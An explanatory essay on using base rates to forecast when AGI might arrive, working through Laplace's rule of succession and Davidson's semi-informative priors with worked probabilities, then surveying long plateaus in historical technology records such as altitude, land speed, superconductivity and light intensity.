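# Base rates for breakthrough timing in AI timeline forecasts

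## What a base rate is and how it becomes a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at comparable cost. A program that could do the desk work of an accountant, an engineer and a historian for no more than their wages would come close. Researchers have pursued something like it since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, usually considered the start of the field, and many governments and companies want to know when it will arrive.

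Nobody has built AGI in some seventy years of trying, so a forecaster who divides successes by years gets a yearly chance of exactly zero. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explainer from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, points out that this calculation rules out AGI ever arriving. Forecasters therefore look at how long other inventions, proofs or projects took, and apply that figure to AGI.

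A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases. If three of twenty attempts at a new kind of engine succeeded within ten years, the base rate of success within a decade is 15%. The set of cases the forecaster chooses for comparison, here the twenty attempts, is called the reference class. Forecasting from a reference class is called taking the outside view, while the inside view uses the details of the case itself, such as its plan and the steps that remain.

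*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) illustrates the difference with a story from Kahneman's career. In 1976 he belonged to a team writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. About a year in, he asked every member to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert on curricula, to recall other teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up and the others had taken between seven and ten years to finish. Kahneman's team finished about eight years later. The expert had known these statistics but had not thought to use them, which fits Kahneman and Lovallo's general claim that people treat the problem in front of them as unique and neglect the record of earlier ones.

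Planners of large building projects now routinely use the outside view. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association encouraged its use alongside traditional methods in 2005. In discussions of AI, however, people also use the phrase for trend lines, deference to experts and even the feeling that a claim sounds too strange to be true. The evidence for the outside view comes mostly from its narrow sense, a count over cases much like the one being forecast. If AGI differs from the members of a class more than they differ from each other, the forecaster is drawing an analogy, however large the sample.

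The event being forecast needs to be defined as carefully as the reference class. In surveys, researchers are usually asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that did all legal work but could not fit a pipe would not qualify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, cites a weaker definition under the same initials, which requires only that machines perform most professions as well as a typical human. Base rates are too coarse to reflect such differences, and Epoch AI lists insensitivity to small changes in the definition of AGI among the weaknesses of the best-known base-rate forecast.

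### From a rate to a date

A forecaster needs a hazard rate to turn a count of past cases into a date. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. For a class of research projects, the simplest estimate divides the number of successes by the total years of trying. If twenty projects ran for a combined 500 years and ten succeeded, the rate is 10/500, or 1/50 per year. The total includes the years spent on the ten projects that did not succeed. A forecaster who leaves out those years, perhaps because failed projects are harder to find in the histories, will get a rate that is too high.

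Call the yearly chance *p*. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* such years in a row is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. Whatever remains is the chance that the event happens within *n* years:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1/50 and *n* = 10, this comes to 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Adding up ten chances of 2% would give 20%, which is slightly too high because the later years matter only if the earlier ones failed. The chance reaches one half after about 34 years, which is the median wait. A forecaster who applied the rate at the end of 2026 would therefore put the median at about 2061.

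The spread around that year is very wide. The same rate gives a one in ten chance of success within little more than five years, and a one in ten chance that the wait exceeds 114 years. If ten years pass without success, the median wait is still 34 years, so the median date moves from 2061 to 2071. A constant hazard rate implies this shift, so a receding date does not by itself show that the forecaster made a mistake.

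The formula assumes that the chance stays constant, the years are independent of one another, and the past cases resemble the new one.

The assumption of a constant rate is the easiest to doubt, since a research field may have far more people and money in its sixth decade than in its first. If the yearly chance is 1/50 for ten years and 1/25 for the next ten, the chance of success over the two decades is about 46%, compared with 33% if it stays at 1/50. A constant rate can also overstate the chance of early success. When a technology needs several separate achievements, the chance of finishing is close to zero in the early years and rises only as those achievements are made.

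*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) shows that a constant yearly rate works badly over long periods, because a year in the Bronze Age held less invention than a year in the 1990s. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC and each year counts as one attempt, AGI has already failed to appear in nearly 7,000 attempts. Davidson instead weights the years so that an average one between 1956 and 2020 counts as one attempt. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then comes to 168 attempts when weighted by world population, 220 by economic growth, and 139 by a rough index of technological progress. The problem is milder over a decade or two, though a constant rate can still be too low for a field that is growing quickly.

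Independence means that one bad year does not make the next one worse. But AI research has gone through "winters", when progress slowed for several years at a time. The formula also treats *p* as known. In practice the forecaster is unsure of it, and each year without success is a reason to lower the estimate. Laplace's rule of succession is the classic way to do this.

### Which cases count

The third assumption, comparability, raises what philosophers call the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025) explain in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that it arises when one case belongs to two classes, neither class contains the other, and the event is more frequent in one than in the other. Their example is a life insurer who wants the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within the year. If the insurer counts only people identical to Alice in every respect, the class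 is empty. The insurer can get enough people to count by including some who are less similar to Alice, but there are many ways to do this, and each gives a different death rate.

Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the problem affect all the main interpretations of probability, including the subjectivist one, so calling the resulting number a degree of belief instead of a frequency doesn't avoid it. Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful, but only for forecasters who make many predictions. If an insurer has two models that disagree about thousands of customers, it can check both against the deaths in that group and correct whichever is wrong. AGI will arrive at most once, so forecasters have no such group to check their models against beforehand.

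Davidson put AGI into four classes and drew a rough yearly rate or an upper limit from each. The table shows most of these figures as waiting times, calculated with the formula above. The calculation holds each rate fixed, whereas Davidson treated the rates as starting values to lower as failures accumulate.

| Reference class | Yearly chance | Chance within ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
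| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 18% | 34 years |
| The same class, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 3% | 208 years |
| High-impact technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | at most 1/100 | at most 10% | at least 69 years |
| Development that transformed work and society | at most 1/130 | at most 7% | at least 90 years |
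| Notable mathematical conjecture | about 1/170 | 6% | 117 years |

AGI arguably belongs in every row except the conjectures, and the median waits range from a few decades to two centuries. The first two rows describe the same class but differ by a factor of six. Part of that gap comes from Davidson's allowance for selection, since a list of technologies that scientific fields set out to build tends to leave out the ones they failed to build. He still considered this class the most informative of the four, because AI research is plainly a serious field with AGI among its aims. He ranked the conjectures last, although they had the best data, because proving a theorem does not look much like building a general intelligence. This is a sharper version of the insurer's trade-off. He found no formula useful for combining the four classes and relied on judgement instead.

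Sarma and colleagues write that AGI is unprecedented and that historical analogies therefore have limited value. But every breakthrough was unprecedented in some respect before it happened, and the curriculum team no doubt thought its project unusual too. Rather than a reason to give up on base rates, the objection is a reason to report any base rate for AGI with its reference class and, preferably, with the rates from a few rival classes.

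### When, how large and how fast

Arguments about AI timelines often conflate the date of a breakthrough with the size of the jump it brings and the speed of progress afterwards, but a hazard rate helps estimate only the date.

Even the date is ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when ordinary products use it, and when it begins to have large effects on society. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A computer scientist who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Gwern Branwen's essay *Timing Technology* collects cases in which people correctly foresaw an invention but were wrong about its date by decades. For example, visitors to the 1964 World's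 Fair in New York saw a videophone, but video calls became ordinary only with the smartphone. The essay draws mostly on ideas that eventually succeeded, so it is better evidence of how widely the dates vary than of how often promising ideas succeed.

Performance records show the size of a jump. A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate. If a speed record has risen by one kilometre an hour each year and a new machine adds forty, the discontinuity is forty years. A plateau is a period of years when the record improves little or not at all, as when nobody beats a sprinting time for fifteen years. Hardware records contain much longer plateaus. A plateau may end in a jump or in slow improvement, and its length alone is not enough to predict which.

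Speed afterwards is a separate matter because progress can be smooth and still very fast. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030 and that AI systems will then automate research, speeding up their own improvement. Yet they assume no large jumps in general capability so long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. These beliefs are compatible because the inputs could also grow very quickly. The common contrast between "slow" and "fast" takeoff, which Sarma and colleagues describe as continuous progress against discontinuous gains, blurs the distinction between how fast progress is and how smooth it is.

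### How forecasters came to use base rates

Early predictions about AI made little use of statistics. In an appendix on the history of the subject, Sarma and colleagues describe the optimism around the Dartmouth workshop, which later accounts tend to exaggerate. A few prominent people made bold claims, but others, including Claude Shannon, were much more cautious. Once the steady growth of computing power had become visible, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil argued that human-level AI would follow when ordinary computers matched the computing capacity of the brain. This argument produced dates that others could check, but it left out algorithms, data and training methods, which also turned out to matter.

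Systematic surveys of researchers came next, in the 2000s and 2010s, and online platforms began to pool forecasts from large crowds. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to hardware with a more careful model, which estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when developers could afford it. A year later her colleague Davidson instead deliberately set aside what AI systems could already do. He asked what someone would believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into the field and that it had not yet succeeded. Other groups, including Epoch AI and the evaluation organisation METR, measure the capabilities of current systems and extend the trend.

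Sarma and colleagues value Davidson's approach mainly as a check on detailed models of AI progress, which may all share a mistake that a base rate from other technologies need not contain. But the check is not fully independent of those models. In some versions of his forecast, Davidson counts attempts by growth in computing power or research effort instead of by calendar years. Those versions give higher chances for the near term because he expects both to grow quickly, which the detailed models also assume.

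## Probability rules for something that has never happened

Dividing successes by attempts gives AGI a probability of zero and gives anything that has never failed a probability of one. By this method, a person who had watched the sun rise three times would be certain that it would rise the next day. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the sunrise to introduce a rule that avoids both extremes, and Davidson began his AGI forecast with that rule.

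### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose that every year of research has the same chance *p* of producing AGI, and that the forecaster has no idea what *p* is. Laplace represented this ignorance by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For any one value, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The average over all values of *p* is

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

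By the same formula, the chance of *n* + 1 failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing that by 1/(*n* + 1), the chance of *n* failures in a row, gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the chance that the next year also fails after *n* years of failure. The chance that the next year succeeds is therefore 1/(*n* + 2).

Epoch AI suggests remembering the result by imagining that the forecaster had seen one "virtual" success and one virtual failure before the real count began. After *n* real failures, the record would then hold one success in *n* + 2 observations.

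Davidson counted each calendar year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as one attempt. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66, or about 1.5%. If 2021 failed as well, the chance for 2022 would be 1/67, and so on. The chance of failure in all sixteen years up to the end of 2036 is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

because all the numbers in between cancel. That leaves about 20% for AGI by 2036. Davidson picked this year to make his result comparable with an earlier guess by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%.

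Davidson rejected the 20% because the same rule, applied at the start of AI research in the 1950s, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Anyone at Dartmouth could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, but Laplace's starting assumption leaves this knowledge out. Since only failures then lower the estimate, an estimate that begins far too high is still too high after 64 failures.

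The early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long one attempt lasts. If each attempt lasts two years, the chance of AGI in the first decade drops from 91% to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%. By 2020 the choice hardly matters, and monthly attempts also give about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Laplace's rule implies a popular rule of thumb that something which has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. Applied to a building that went up a month ago, it predicts demolition in about another month. Davidson points out that this ignores what people already know about roughly how long buildings stand. The rule of thumb becomes reasonable only when something has lasted much longer than anyone expected at the start.

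### Four choices in place of one rule

Davidson kept Laplace's method of updating after failures but let the forecaster choose four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance of success assigned to the first unit of effort, before any failure. The number of virtual successes controls how quickly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. The start date determines which failures count, and the definition of a trial determines how many there have been. The calculation using Laplace's rule has a first-trial probability of 1/2, one virtual success, a start date of 1956 and one trial per calendar year.

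Write the first-trial probability as 1/*N* and the number of virtual successes as *v*. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

With one virtual success this becomes 1/(*N* + *n*), as though the forecaster had started with one success in *N* imaginary trials and then added *n* real failures. The chance that the next *m* trials all fail is again a product in which most terms cancel, leaving (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). The chance of success within those *m* trials is the remainder:

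*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Davidson's preferred starting value was 1/300. With 64 failures and sixteen years to go, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or 4.2%. A starting value of 1/2 gives Laplace's 20%.

With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/*N* implies an even chance of success within the first *N* − 1 trials. For a first-year probability of 1/300, that is 299 years. If the yearly chance stayed at 1/300, the median wait would be 208 years. The wait is about ninety years longer under this rule because the estimate falls after each failure.

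In this version the record of failure lowers the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, whereas under Laplace's rule it lowers the chance from 1/2 to 1/66. Davidson concluded that decades of failure are weak grounds for dismissing AGI in the near future. A forecaster who puts the chance by 2036 well below 5% must have thought, before research began, that AGI would probably take many centuries.

The number of virtual successes represents how confident the forecaster was about the difficulty of the task. If a forecaster starts at 1/100 and then sees fifty failures, the estimate falls to 1/150 with one virtual success and to 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson found 1/600 much too low, because fifty failures are unsurprising when each year has a 1% chance of success. With ten virtual successes, the estimate is still 1/110 after a hundred failures. He thought this was too small a drop, since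 a true rate of 1/100 would produce that many failures in a row only about 37% of the time.

A high number of virtual successes makes sense if many close precedents took about the same time, and a low number if their times varied. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1. The choice matters little for AGI if the starting probability is low. With a starting probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.6% with half a virtual success and 4.2% with one.

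The start date has a similarly modest effect. Davidson considered 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, and 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy a machine with roughly the computing power of a human brain. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, these dates give 4.1% and 4.8%. A start in 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols, gives 2.3%. Even 5000 BC gives about 3% with the lower weights Davidson gave ancient years. A late start matters more when the first-trial probability is high, because it removes failures that would lower the estimate. At 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance from 8.9% to 12%.

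### Where 1 in 300 comes from

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson took it from the four reference classes in the earlier table. For the most informative class, technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, he listed eleven successes with a median completion time of 75 years. At face value, an even chance within 75 years means a first-trial probability of 1/76, which would give about a 10% chance by 2036, but that figure isn't adjusted for the failures missing from the list.

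Davidson's conservative estimate of 1/300 gives a field a 25% chance of reaching its goal in its first century. His optimistic estimate of 1/50 gives it a 50% chance in fifty years. He also set a floor of 1/3000, because a lower value would give a well-funded field less than about a 3% chance of achieving one of its central aims in a hundred years of sustained work. He thought that was too pessimistic given science's past record.

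He used two of the other classes to cap the starting chance. Scientific fields were working on several high-impact technologies in 2020, and a starting chance much above 1/100 for each would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. AGI also cannot be more likely than the arrival of at least one transformative technology, which led him to a limit of 1/130. The rate for mathematical conjectures fell within these limits.

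A high first-trial probability also has the odd consequence that years of failure greatly raise the probability that AGI is impossible. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the failures up to 2020 raise this to 23%. With 1/10, they raise it to 67%, because AGI would probably have been developed by then if it were possible. Davidson found an increase of that size implausible and took it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

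He chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300, "perhaps higher". The ends of the range give probabilities of 1.5% and 8.9% by 2036. He described all his arguments for these values as fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. Reviewers suggested further classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality or turning lead into gold cheaply. A forecaster who gave much weight to the ancient ambitions would start from a far lower probability.

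The economist Robin Hanson began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions in the introduction, with those that make the reader search for them. Davidson's formula fits on one line, but the difference between 1.5% and 8.9% comes entirely from judgements about which past cases resemble AGI and how much to discount a list of successes.

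### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar-year trial counts the same whether a handful of people or tens of thousands are working on AI. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. He used a percentage because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires. Under this definition, going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

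This choice also follows from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let *A* be the level of technology, *L* the number of researchers and *δ* a positive constant. Technology then grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *δLA*^*φ*

If *φ* is positive, earlier discoveries make later research more productive, and if it is negative, ideas become harder to find. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology grew at a fairly steady percentage rate, which suggests that *φ* is below 1. In that case the level of technology, *A*, is proportional to *R*^(1/(1 − *φ*)), where *R* is total researcher-years so far. If *φ* is 0.5, for example, technology grows as the square of *R*, so a 1% rise in *R* always raises technology by about 2%. Davidson also assumed that each 1% rise in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI,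 which implies that each 1% rise in researcher-years also has a constant chance of producing it.

To set a first-trial probability for the new unit, he assumed that 1/300 per year was right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. AI research was growing at about 11%, judging by the number of published papers, so one year of it counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. The 64 past failures then count as about 160, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40, which makes the chance of AGI by 2036 roughly 40/(300 + 160 + 39), or 8%. Faster growth also adds to the failures, so the chance rises by somewhat less than two and a half times.

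In the last version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop an AI system. To convert between computation and research, Davidson used OpenAI's work on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. Researcher-years roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

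The result also depended on how fast computation would grow. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. He assumed that the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million in a conservative case and $100 billion in an aggressive one. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the largest in 2020, had cost about $4.6 million to train. The chance of AGI by 2036 came to 7% in the conservative case and 13% in the aggressive one.

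Davidson averaged these figures with three estimates based on biology. One assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in its first thirty years. The other two also draw on the far greater amount of computation that animal nervous systems performed during evolution, and they count failures only from a level of computation that AI developers had reached shortly before 2020. The average was 15%, and this late start accounts for part of the increase. Davidson conceded that the biological estimates strayed from his aim of ignoring how AI works.

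| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined these figures for AGI by 2036 in a weighted average, adjusting the weights for the failures up to 2020. Suppose a forecaster trusts two rules equally in 1956, one giving AGI an 80% chance by 2020 and the other 1%. AGI's absence in 2020 is much more likely under the pessimistic rule, so that rule's weight should rise from 50% to 83%. Davidson showed that a forecaster who doesn't adjust the weights will give contradictory answers to the same question, depending on its wording.

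His central forecast gave an initial weight of 30% to each definition of a trial and 10% to AGI being impossible, which put the probability of AGI at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, no weight on computation and 20% on impossibility, he got 1% by 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, mostly late start dates and rapid growth, he got 18%. He set the weights by intuition, so the range of 1% to 18% reflects the spread of his own judgements.

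A single figure such as 8% also doesn't show how confident the forecaster is in it. Two people may both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, one after a thousand test tosses and the other without having seen the coin. The number of virtual successes reflects this difference, but it is lost in the final average. Someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for early AGI might reasonably pay more attention to the 18% than to the 8%.

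### The same rule at the end of 2026

If nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failed trials, with ten years left until the end of 2036. The calendar-year rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300 then gives 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 2.6%. This figure and the last two columns of the table are new calculations using Davidson's formula, not results he published.

| First-trial probability | By 2036, from the end of 2020 | By 2036, from the end of 2026 | By 2042, from the end of 2026 |
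|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 12% | 18% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 drops from 4.2% (16/379) when calculated in 2020 to 2.6% (10/379) when calculated in 2026. The denominator stays the same because each year that passes adds one failure and removes one future trial, so the chance falls by 1/379, about a quarter of a percentage point, every year. Almost all of the drop comes from the shorter time remaining, and the chance of AGI within the next sixteen years is barely different in 2026 from what it was in 2020. If trials are counted in researcher-years, with growth still at 11%, the chance of AGI by 2036 drops from about 8% to about 5%.

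The calendar-year rule takes account of only one fact about the years from 2020 to 2026, which is that AGI did not arrive. AI systems improved enormously in that time, but the rule would give the same 2.6% if research had stood still. Davidson advised readers who could rule out AGI for a few years, judging by the systems of the day, to count those years as failures in advance. Ruling it out until 2025 reduced his central forecast for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. AGI did not arrive by then, so his full model also gives 4.6% from the end of 2025, if his 2020 forecasts of growth in research and computation still hold.

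These low figures imply a very distant median. Epoch AI's summary of the full model puts the 10% point at about 2044 and the 50% point after 2100. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, an online discussion from late 2025, one participant recalled that Davidson's 2021 report implied a much longer wait than Cotra's model, whose median was about thirty years. The participant also remembered that a later report, based on computing power, implied a much shorter wait. Davidson developed that model too, so the 2021 figure is a poor guide to what he came to expect after using more of the evidence.

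### Objections and replies

Davidson listed ignoring current AI systems as one of his framework's main weaknesses, since some people consider them the most important evidence available. As a result, the forecasts for the first few years are too high. The calendar-year rule gave AGI nearly the same chance of arriving in 2021 as in 2036, although the systems of 2020 were plainly far from AGI. Evidence of rapid progress could also raise the later figures, so the omission does not bias the whole forecast in one direction.

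The formula also works badly for a forecaster who is confident of success by some deadline. Suppose AGI needs at least 10^20 computer operations and, with 90% confidence, no more than 10^40. If each tenfold increase is one trial, the formula gives more than a 50% chance of success by 10^23. Most of the probability falls near the lower limit because the formula always keeps a long tail of very late dates. Davidson recommended spreading the probability evenly over the tenfold increases in such cases.

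Assuming a constant chance of success is unrealistic too, since AGI probably needs many achievements and could hardly have arrived in 1957. Davidson's simplest reply was to start counting later, for example in 1966 if there was no hope of success in the first decade. He admitted that this is crude, since the real chance would have risen gradually.

He also built models in which AGI requires several achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. To compare them fairly, he gave every model the same chance of AGI in the first hundred years, about 25% with his preferred inputs. The chance by 2036 was 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. More requirements raise the chance by 2036 because they shift probability from the early years, when success was impossible, to later ones. When the achievements had to come in a fixed order, the yearly chance stayed low for longer,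 but after about fifty years it was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

These models assume that the forecaster does not know how many achievements remain, and a forecaster who does know can get a very different answer. Suppose that three independent achievements are still missing after 64 years of trying. Even with Laplace's generous starting chance of 1/2 for each, the probability of completing all three by 2036 is only 0.8%. The result is the same whether AGI originally needed three achievements or a thousand, because the achievements are independent and the completed ones therefore give no evidence about the rest. In AI, success at one task often helps with others, so 0.8% is probably too low. Still, a forecaster's beliefs about the remaining steps can matter far more than the exact form of the probability rule.

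In Appendix 12 of the report, Davidson defended the formula more generally, arguing that a forecaster can ignore trials and treat it as a direct statement of belief about how much effort AGI will take. With one virtual success, the chance that AGI first arrives in year *n* is about (*N* − 1)/(*N* − 1 + *n*)². This curve starts near 1/*N*, declines slowly and has a long tail. He argued that other curves expressing similar uncertainty would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two. With a starting chance of 1/300, for example, holding the yearly chance constant gives 5.2% instead of 4.2%.

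Davidson called this argument "not water-tight", and it depends on holding his other judgements fixed. Someone who thinks that AGI requires an unusually long chain of discoveries would also lower the chance of success in the first century, and then the factor of two would no longer apply. But the defence is fairly convincing for people who accept his inputs, because a factor of two is small compared with the tenfold range he allowed for the first-trial probability.

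A reader commenting on Epoch AI's explainer criticized the use of a first-trial probability. The commenter accepted a series of trials as a rough model but denied that anyone can pick out a clear-cut "first trial" or give it a sensible probability, let alone one that bears on all later trials. On this view, the framework is "useless" rather than semi-informative. Taken literally, the first-trial probability is strange, since nobody has direct evidence about the chance of inventing AGI in the first year after Dartmouth.

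A first-trial probability of 1/300, however, is equivalent to a 25% chance of success within a century of sustained research, which people can compare with the history of other fields. A forecaster who fixes the chance for a century also gets nearly the same results whether a trial lasts a month or a year, so the arbitrary choice of unit matters little. But restating the number adds no evidence for it. The support for 25%, rather than 10% or 50%, is still a list of eleven successes and a guess about how many failures are missing from it.

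## Long plateaus in hardware records

Lists of successful inventions tend to omit failed attempts. Performance records have less of this problem because the world's longest bridge has a length every year, even in years when nobody builds a longer one. A forecaster can count those years to see how often a technology stops improving and for how long.

*Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, counts periods of progress and plateaus in eleven series of measurements. AI Impacts is a research group that looks to the history of technology for evidence about AI. Three of the series come from Devendra Sahal's book *Patterns of Technological Innovation* (1981) and the others from the group's own study of sudden jumps. Heninger found 23 periods of progress, lasting 5 to 78 years and averaging 20, and 18 plateaus, lasting 5 to 53 years and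 averaging 21.

| Measure | Data | Start of each plateau (length in years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors, average | 1920–1970 | 1940 (30, to the end of the data) |
| Pulling force of locomotives, average | 1904–1967 | 1955 (10) |
| Efficiency of steam power plants, average | 1920–1970 | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10, to the end of the data) |
| Highest altitude reached by a person | 1920–2023 | 1935 (16), 1970 (53, to the end of the data) |
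| Land speed | 1898–1997 | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) |
| Tallest structure | 1950–2020 | 1963 (46) |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1910–2020 | 1988 (27) |
| Particle accelerator energy | 1930–2010 | 1935 (5), 1960 (20) |
| Light intensity | 1936–2010 | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
| Capacity times distance of optical fibre | 1975–2000 | 1985 (5) |
| Longest bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937 (45) |

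The plateaus total 376 years and the periods of progress about 460, so plateaus make up about 45% of the years. This share and the probabilities below are new calculations from Heninger's figures, not results that AI Impacts published.

Heninger identified the plateaus by eye from each chart, without any statistical test, so another reader would probably draw some of the boundaries elsewhere. During both accelerator plateaus, the record kept rising, but much more slowly.

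### Altitude, land speed, superconductors and light

Balloonists and pilots doubled the human altitude record between 1923 and 1935, from 11 to 22 kilometres. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) lists no new record for the next sixteen years. Heninger, who also wrote this study, guesses that the Second World War drew research into areas more important to the war effort. That can explain only part of the gap, because the plateau began four years before the war and continued for six years after it. Rocket-powered aircraft broke the record in 1951. Yuri Gagarin reached 327 kilometres ten years later, and in 1970 the crew of Apollo 13 travelled 400,171 kilometres from Earth.

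Nobody travelled farther from Earth than the Apollo 13 crew for 56 years, the longest plateau in the collection. Artemis II's four astronauts passed that distance on 6 April 2026 on their way around the Moon (NASA, 2026). They reached 406,771 kilometres (ScienceAlert, 2026), less than 2% farther than Apollo 13. Rockets of the 1960s could already carry people almost as far. The record lasted because no government sent a crew to the Moon between 1972 and 2026, and crews had no destination beyond it.

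The land speed record stalled three times in the twentieth century. Wheel-driven cars held it through 1963, when the first turbojet vehicles appeared, and according to AI Impacts (2019), none has held it since 1964. The jets ended a 24-year plateau, but another began within seven years of their arrival and lasted until 1997, when Andy Green drove the jet car ThrustSSC at 763 miles per hour (1,228 km/h), faster than sound. Heninger's data end with that drive. Freethink's *Why has no one broken the land speed record for 25 years?* reports that the record still stood more than 25 years later, so a fourth plateau, not included in the data, has lasted about as long as the third.

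Superconductors carry electric current without resistance below a critical temperature, measured in kelvins (K), or degrees above absolute zero. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, trace the record critical temperature from 4.2 K for mercury in 1911 to 23.2 K for a niobium compound in 1974. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* shows that the next advance came in 1986, when a copper-oxide ceramic reached 35 K. Related ceramics reached 93 K in 1987 and 133 K in 1993. The record at ordinary pressure then stayed at 133 K for 33 years.

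Heninger counts one plateau here, from 1988 to 2015, when a hydrogen compound under very high pressure set a new record. He leaves out the twelve-year plateau from 1974 to 1986, which is barely visible on a chart that extends to much higher temperatures. The field has one or two plateaus depending on which dates and pressures are counted, and the longest lasts from two decades to more than three.

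Deng and colleagues ended the plateau in the record for superconducting temperature at ordinary pressure in March 2026, using the same mercury-based ceramic that had set the record in 1993. The ceramic's critical temperature rises under pressure, so they squeezed small crystals between two diamonds, cooled them to 4.2 K and then suddenly released the pressure. The sudden release seems to leave strain or defects in the crystal that preserve part of the gain. One sample, squeezed to nearly 190,000 times atmospheric pressure, began to superconduct at 151 K after the pressure was released. When the team released the pressure at 77 K instead of 4.2 K, the sample's critical temperature was only 139 K.

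The improvement is fragile. Warming another sample to room temperature lowered its critical temperature from 147 K to 143 K, and the figure was only about 140 K once the sample was out of the diamond press. According to a UC Davis news article, the improved state lasts up to two weeks. In Irving (2026), *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors*, a member of the team calls the result a major step toward practical superconductors that work at room temperature and pressure. The result is a record, but a forecaster who had required a stable material could argue that the plateau continues.

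The record for light intensity has stalled under two technologies. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* estimates that it grew by only about 0.4% a year between 424 BC and 1943. The most intense source in 1943 was the argon flash, in which an explosion heats argon gas until it glows. Thermodynamics limits the intensity of sources that glow from heat, and AI Impacts finds that they have improved little since. The record stood for 17 years, until the arrival in 1960 of the laser, which is not subject to that limit. Lasers raised the record ten-billion-fold in 16 years, after which it stalled for another 19.

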